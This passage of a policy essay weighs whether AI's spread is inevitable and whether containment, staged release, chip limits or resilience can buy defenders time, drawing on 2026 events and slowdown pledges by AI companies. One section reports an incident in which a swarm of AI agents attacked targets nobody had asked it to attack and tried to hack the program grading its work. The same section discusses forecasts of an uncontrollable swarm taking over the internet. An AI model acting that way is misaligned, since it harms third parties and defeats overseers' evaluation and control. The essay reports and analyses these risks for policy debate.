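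Barry's estimate is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, by Fasano and colleagues, that models similarly capable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". If GLM-5.3 is as capable as closed models were six or seven months before its August release, it matches the best models of January or February, but Mythos Preview came out in April. Barry and Anthropic could both be right if GLM-5.3 can do the same sort of thing as Mythos Preview but less reliably. A tool that often fails gives defenders more time than one that usually works, but they would still be unwise to plan on more than an extra month or two.

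### Users who were still waiting for repairs

Each of Mozilla's 423 repairs protected users only after they installed a new version of Firefox that included it. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a repair, to protect people who are slow to update. In this case it published a small sample early, because it thought other developers urgently needed to see what the models could do.

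*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could be used to attack Firefox users after Mozilla published a fix but before the fix reached them.

The technology arrived before those users were ready, even though Mozilla had done its part. Repairs also have to spread, and they spread unevenly. Firefox has about 200 million users. If 95% of them installed an update within a month (an invented figure), ten million would still lack it. Browsers are an easy case because most update themselves. Hospital equipment and factory controllers may run for years without software updates, sometimes because the manufacturer no longer exists.

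This also gives software makers a way to be ready sooner that doesn't depend on restricting AI. If a company publishes a repair and ships it the same day or soon after, users are exposed for less time. Developers of open-source software would find that hard, because they normally work in public.

The strain was visible by late October. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerabilities that some people called "Black October". They included flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and in GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code.

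Lambert, who has generally favoured open models, thinks that more people and money are now going into repairs. He sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. He may be right, but responders would also be strained if attackers were getting ahead, and attackers who get into a network often wait before doing anything noticeable. Lambert expects the number of known vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time before it levels off.

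## Testing the claim as an argument against containing AI

"Technology always spreads" is an argument for giving up on containing AI only if it means roughly that a dangerous capability will reach dangerous recipients before safeguards are ready, under every policy that governments and companies could feasibly adopt. Mozilla, for example, repaired hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but a freely downloadable AI model could still help someone attack users who were slow to install the repairs. The argument works only if cases like this are the general rule.

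That claim has four parts, about spread, recipients, timing and policy, and the sceptic needs all four to be true. Someone who is 90% sure of each part, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 66% sure of the whole claim.

The word "every" makes the part about policy the hardest to prove. If defenders are exposed for (*w* − *e*) − (*s* + *d*) months, the sceptic has to show that this number stays above zero for every feasible combination of early warning (*e*) and added delay (*d*). A single feasible combination that reduces it to zero would refute that part of the claim.

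Containment can be worthwhile even if it leaves criminals some time to attack. If they attack at a steady rate, cutting that time from twelve months to four prevents about two-thirds of the attacks. So a sceptic who calls containment pointless must also argue either that no feasible policy shortens the time by much, or that the drawbacks of shortening it would outweigh the benefits.

"Feasible" can also make the claim true by definition, as "powerful" can. If it covers only what governments already do, the claim is a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts. The claim is false if "feasible" covers everything physically possible, because governments could close every large data centre. The useful meaning is between these two, and covers what leaders would do if they thought the danger serious enough. That can change quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports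 that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. In September 2026 he endorsed one within an hour of its publication.

### Which parts history can support

The part of the argument about spread has the best historical support, since people usually adopt useful things that get cheaper. But the direct evidence about AI is better, and with it the argument barely needs historical examples such as pickaxes and printing presses. The cost of matching a given model falls several-fold each year, and open-weight models have been trailing the best closed ones by three to ten months.

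Violent groups have obtained some powerful technologies but not others. Revolutionaries soon got hold of dynamite, while Aum Shinrikyo failed to make a working biological weapon despite having money and scientists. Only trials in which novices use current models can settle whether AI now supplies what the cult lacked.

Past cases are useful on timing because they show how slowly organisations change, as factory owners did when they adopted electricity. But we can't use them to work out how many months a water company needs to replace its control software.

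History offers the least evidence about policy, which is where sceptics of containment need it most. The states able to make a technology have rarely all worked together to contain it, and in the best-documented case, nuclear weapons, forecasters overestimated how many countries would get them. Whether such an effort could work for AI depends on facts that can't be learned from earlier technologies, such as how small a dangerous training run would have to be for inspectors to miss it.

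### Five policies and what would defeat them

People use "containment" for policies with very different aims, so a claim about spread can be fatal to one and irrelevant to another.

| Policy | Aim | A claim that would defeat it | A claim that would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent prohibition | Nobody ever has the capability | Somebody will build it eventually, whatever the law says | Most people will use AI products |
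| Agreed pause or slower pace at the frontier | More time before anyone builds a more capable system | Outsiders or cheats will build it about as soon as the others would have | Last year's abilities keep getting cheaper |
| Release to defenders first | Repairs before attackers have an equally good model | Attackers will have one before defenders can repair anything important | Attackers will have one eventually |
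| Limits on chips | Few organisations can train the best models | Rivals can match the best models with the chips they can still get | People can run good models at home |
| Limits on open weights | No uncontrolled copies of a dangerous model | A developer outside the limits will soon publish an equally good one | Copying published weights costs almost nothing |

Permanent prohibition is the easiest form of containment to argue against, because a claim with no date attached, such as Bostrom's completion conjecture, is nearly enough to rule it out. Many supporters of containment also reject it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders does want to make the most advanced AI illegal, but even a ban that eventually failed could delay that AI by years.

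The Mythos Preview episode is the main test so far of releasing a model to defenders first. This policy fails if similar models spread before defenders can fix their software. That didn't happen with Firefox, since Mozilla made hundreds of repairs before an open model with similar abilities arrived, but it may happen with a volunteer project that has one maintainer.

Supporters and critics of export controls on chips can cite the same fact. Anthropic writes in a paper on competition with China that Chinese AI companies are "not far behind" American ones on model intelligence. A sceptic could take this as proof that the controls don't work. Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese companies back, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the controls. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation because it benefits from limits on its competitors.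 Closing the loopholes and seeing whether the gap grows would show who is right.

The argument against containing AI is strongest for open-weight models, because the most capable ones are Chinese and an American limit would not cover them. Xi Jinping has backed open weights, and the Stanford scholar Graham Webster notes that Chinese rules target political content more than catastrophic misuse, according to The Next Web. The White House's voluntary reviews of some closed models for cyber risk reportedly exclude open models. But Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3 is a small sign that a Chinese company might accept some limit.

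### Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the fullest case that governments would give up a great deal for non-proliferation and gain little. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may justify extraordinary government action. In their view, a measure is more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm occurs, burdens companies instead of those who would cause the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

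Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading took a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The effort worked as well as it did because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. Opponents of containing AI argue that it has no such physical bottleneck, that its core techniques are well known, and that other states can match the leading models within months. They add that open models are also only months behind, and conclude that restrictions can delay AI's spread by a few months at most.

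A government that wanted more time would have to keep adding controls. It would restrict open models, then restrict the access that companies sell to their own models, then require a license for each new release. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of non-proliferation where they would stop, and whether they would also limit the movement of AI researchers between countries. They expect governments to keep these powers after the emergency ends, because AI won't be the last digital technology that is both useful and dangerous.

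One of their precedents is a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covers only people who knowingly aid a crime through their instructions.

Kapoor and Narayanan also object that non-proliferation relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could undo the policy, leaving a country that had relied on it with few other defenses.

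Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. When worms began to spread across the internet, nobody restricted computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. Programs that find flaws far faster than any human have been free to download for years, and they mostly help defenders, who can inspect their own systems more closely than an attacker can. Kapoor and Narayanan admit the transition was painful, and that for a while fifteen-year-olds could take down major shopping sites.

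For AI, they want the same kind of work in schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices. To guard against biological attacks, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find the gaps. Like Suleyman, they use the word "inevitably". They write that dangerous capabilities will inevitably become widely available, and they give this as a reason to prepare.

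### What a few months are worth

Some defenders can do a lot in a few months, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Anthropic says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during a delay of at least six weeks (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Both organisations had money, staff and very good models, which a county hospital lacks. But hospitals run software that larger organisations maintain, so they benefit too if they install the updates.

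Delay can also help people build resilience, as it did in Project Glasswing. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but not enough. They worry mainly that governments will delay instead of preparing, because restricting a few companies is easier than organising thousands of schools and hospitals. That is plausible, and a government could guard against it by tying each delay to specific preparations, so that everyone can see whether they have been made.

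They also allow for modest delay. They write that government testing of models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time, and that restricting access might help in the short run. They describe chip export controls as a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree. Their views on all of this are close to Toner's. They do oppose government attempts to keep an ability from the public permanently.

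Their objection about escalating powers is harder to answer. A rule that delays each new model for six months has a clear limit, but the government would need it for every later model too, so the office that enforces it would be permanent. Governments also license medicines through permanent offices, and most people accept that. Someone who doesn't trust governments to control information will see more danger in such an office for AI.

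Resilience, the alternative Kapoor and Narayanan propose, must also be feasible. They say it requires action by many more people and organisations than non-proliferation does, and that the US federal government isn't known for being good at this kind of work. If a sceptic rules out an agreement between governments because the politics are hopeless, the same standard may rule out a national programme to secure every hospital.

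Kapoor and Narayanan expect dangerous abilities to spread and want to limit the damage. Barnett and colleagues, writing for Mechanize, welcome the outcome they predict. They end by saying that little can stop full automation and that "We should be glad." Evidence that a pause would work might change Kapoor and Narayanan's minds about pausing, but it would be bad news to Barnett and colleagues, who think delay deprives people of cures and wealth. To change their minds, someone would have to argue that the automated world could turn out badly, and their essay considers neither misuse of AI nor loss of control over it.

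Amodei agrees with Barnett and colleagues about the cures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He still wants to slow AI development because he thinks the risks are much larger than they do.

### When one developer is enough

So far the danger has come from people who misuse AI, so the number of people who have it matters a great deal. Amodei also worries that developers could lose control of their own systems. If one company's model escaped and caused a disaster, it would make little difference how many other companies had such a model.

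Amodei bases this partly on a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. He thinks that within six to twelve months of his writing, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He says similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

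This forecast is one man's judgement, and a contained incident is a long way from control of the internet. But the forecast doesn't depend on AI reaching criminals or rogue states, so evidence about whether AI spreads to them doesn't count for or against it. To use inevitability as an objection here, a sceptic would have to claim that somebody will build an uncontrollable system before anyone learns how to control it, whatever governments and companies do. Past cases are little help in testing that claim, because earlier technologies didn't act on their own.

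Toner says that her argument for adaptation does not apply to this risk. People have long experience with new tools reaching bad actors but none with building machines more capable than themselves, so she is "much less sanguine" that adapting would be enough. Adapting would still do some good, because repairing software flaws would reduce the damage from a swarm that attacks through them, but it would not change the swarm's aims.

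On the other hand, loss of control may be easier for policy to address. Regulators who want to prevent it have to watch the few companies at the frontier, which Toner calls a frontier target. Cheap copies of old models matter less, because those models did not pose this threat when they were new. This would change if a dangerous model's parameters leaked, since careless users could then lose control of it in many places.

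Many of Toner's disagreements with supporters of non-proliferation turned out to be about which danger they had in mind. When she pressed people who argued in terms of terrorism, she often found that they feared AI takeover at least as much and expected progress to be so fast that restrictions would be needed only briefly. She thinks they talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. This makes them appear to want permanent, intrusive controls on the public, and a sceptic can refute that proposal without addressing the temporary restrictions they actually support.

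### Whether the belief brings about the outcome

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Critics of technological inevitability often argue similarly that if every company thinks the others will build a dangerous system regardless, each has a reason to build it first.

Whether this is right depends on what each company gains from racing. Suppose two companies each choose to slow down or race. The numbers below show how good each result is for the company choosing.

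| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| This company races | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks there is a probability *q* that the other will slow down, slowing down is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Slowing down is better when *q* is above two-thirds. A company that is 80% sure its rival will slow down will therefore slow down too, while one that has read that nobody can stop the race, and so puts the chance at 30%, will race. Both companies would have preferred to slow down together. In this situation, believing that the race is inevitable helps bring it about.

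If the 3 were a 5, racing against a rival that has slowed down would bring the best result, perhaps a monopoly. Racing would then be better whatever the company expected its rival to do. To slow down, the companies would need an agreement with inspections or penalties that made racing less attractive.

We don't know which set of numbers is closer to the truth, and the answer may vary between companies and between countries. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would prove this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". That test doesn't work, because slowing down alone brings the worst result under both sets of numbers, so even a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would refuse. A company's willingness to let outsiders check what it does is a better sign of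 its sincerity.

Forecasts of disaster can also prevent what they predict, as Kennedy hoped his warning about nuclear weapons would. This seems to depend on whether listeners believe afterward that they can act. In his essay, Amodei calls humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable", then tries to plan for it.

None of this shows that the belief in inevitability is false, since a belief can be true and still do harm. But someone who says a race can't be stopped may be influencing it, so they should have good evidence before making that claim to the people running it.

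### The slowdown commitments of 2026

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Their employers followed in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers.

On 12 September, Amodei wrote that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had, not that training should halt. His plan has three steps, and he immediately committed Anthropic to the first.

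- Each leading company gives a team of independent evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Three rivals responded the same day. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed towards the right path but that the details needed work. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. He expected progress to stay rapid but to be "slower than it otherwise could be", and thought the slowdown was worthwhile. *Sam Altman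 tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman told the council later that month that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, and called for global standards.

The US government was less keen. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his first, but it did not slow anyone down.

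On 30 November, Amodei announced more concrete steps. He said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and safety training. He said that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

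The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. According to The Straits Times, it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, though he says it may grow. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, found it so small that he could hardly find words for it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the AI race to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour. He had earlier complained that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 instead of stopping, but now thinks 85 would have been a fairer description of Amodei's position. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude models will follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting fourteen days for each would add only twelve weeks.

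Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei defending the other measure, the delay to training. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is a very substantial sacrifice for one company, but in September he had written that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and these measures fall far short of that.

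OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. At each agreed threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before going further. The company also says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a company would pass the check.

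Companies need a common way to measure models if they are to share thresholds. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a measure based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures on the same measure. He welcomed the idea but said the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could stay under the limit while making its models much more capable.

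Some critics object to who is setting the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable and that regulation changes what companies find profitable, so he wants governments to write the rules, not a company currently winning the race. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, warned that a few powerful companies in one country would set the limits for everyone. Both objections affect whether other countries would join a slowdown, but not whether one would work.

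### Whether rivals would catch up

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei accepts much of this objection. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, and that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed any further.

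The room that leaves depends on how fast each side would move. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose a dangerous level of AI ability is 24 months of ordinary progress away for American companies and 30 months away for Chinese ones.

| American pace | Chinese pace | Americans reach it | Chinese reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
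| Twice ordinary | Ordinary | Month 12 | Month 30 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Month 24 | Month 30 |
| Ordinary | Twice ordinary | Month 24 | Month 15 |

In the second row, the Americans gain the extra year that Amodei wants and still arrive first, because they have given up only their acceleration. In the third, they have lost the lead by nine months. The objection is right if Chinese companies can also double their pace, and much weaker if they can't. Their shortage of chips would hold them back, since AI-assisted research still needs computing power for experiments. They would also have less to copy if American models improved more slowly. But better methods could leak, and the chip controls have loopholes.

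The numbers are invented, and the real lead is uncertain. Open Chinese models trail the best released American ones by months, but companies in both countries may have better unreleased models. If the true lead is about six months and both sides can accelerate, American companies cannot gain a year or two without an agreement with China.

Huamani and Chan report that Amodei ranks possible agreements from easiest to hardest. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next would come testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and then a speed limit on self-improving AI. A full slowdown or pause would be the hardest. Amodei argues that a country loses little strategic advantage by going from extremely fast to only somewhat fast, and compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side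 able to deter the other.

Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks a slowdown is possible in theory but calls the necessary cooperation "highly unrealistic" given the state of the world. Her judgement is about politics in 2026 and applies most strongly to the hardest agreements on Amodei's list. Amodei says the United States and China have already taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. IFP recommends that the two governments use their existing AI talks to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities, and to prepare ways of checking that each side follows them.
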